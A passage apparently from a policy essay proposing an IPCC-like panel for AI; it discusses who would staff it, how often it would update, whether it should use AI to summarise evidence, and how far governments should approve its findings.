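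Such exchanges need people and money. The UN panel, whose themes already mix technical and social questions, seems to have no political scientist, sociologist or historian. A group on institutions would need at least a dozen such people, from different regions because the relevant tax and labour laws are national. It would also need a permanent office to keep the exchanges going after each report.

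The groups would not all have to publish at the same speed. Medical researchers continually update some reviews as new trials appear, and a capabilities chapter could work the same way. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German "living outlook" on the next three years of AI progress, shows both the appeal and the risk of this approach. The page gives the dates of its latest update and latest expert review, both 6 August 2026 in one version. AI tools monitor developments, and a notice warns that they may miss or misread some, although experts check the summaries.

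The IPCC faces the same choice about using AI in its own work. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) consider scenarios that range from the rapid adoption of AI agents to a public backlash against AI. They stress that the IPCC has a social function as well as a technical one: it gives people a shared account of reality. A panel on AI would put that function at particular risk if it used AI to summarise the evidence. It could reasonably use AI to find papers, but named people should make the judgements.

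Changing the scenarios every month would also cause a problem, because few studies would use the same ones. A workable compromise would be to publish numbered editions, updating the scenarios once a year and the evidence on capabilities more often.

### Government approval

Of the IPCC's components, government approval transfers worst to AI. It gives governments a stake in the findings, which matters most for countries that do little of the research. Pearce and Mahony report that India took only a limited part in the IPCC, partly because many people there distrusted it as a vehicle for Western diplomatic power. Countries without leading AI companies have similar grounds for suspicion, and a vote on the text would give them some protection.

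But much of the research on structural AI risk is about governments themselves. Delegates would be voting on whether states that automate their police and civil service stop listening to their citizens. In 2014, government delegates removed graphs of emissions by income group from an IPCC summary. Delegates would probably also remove a chart showing which governments depend least on their own taxpayers.

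Pearce and Mahony reject the usual reason for accepting this drawback, which is that policymakers need a single agreed message. They say social research has shown this to be wrong, because politicians routinely weigh conflicting opinions. Experts disagree about the link between taxes and representation, so an honest summary would have to report that disagreement, which line-by-line approval tends to remove.

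A narrower form of approval might keep some of the benefit. Governments could approve the questions and the list of scenarios at the start, and leave the findings to the authors. They could still obstruct the work, since some have opposed particular words in IPCC outlines, so the rules should let a minority of countries keep a storyline that the majority wants to drop. Governments could also approve definitions. If finance ministries had agreed in advance how to calculate the share of revenue that comes from wages, they would find it hard to dispute the figure when it fell.
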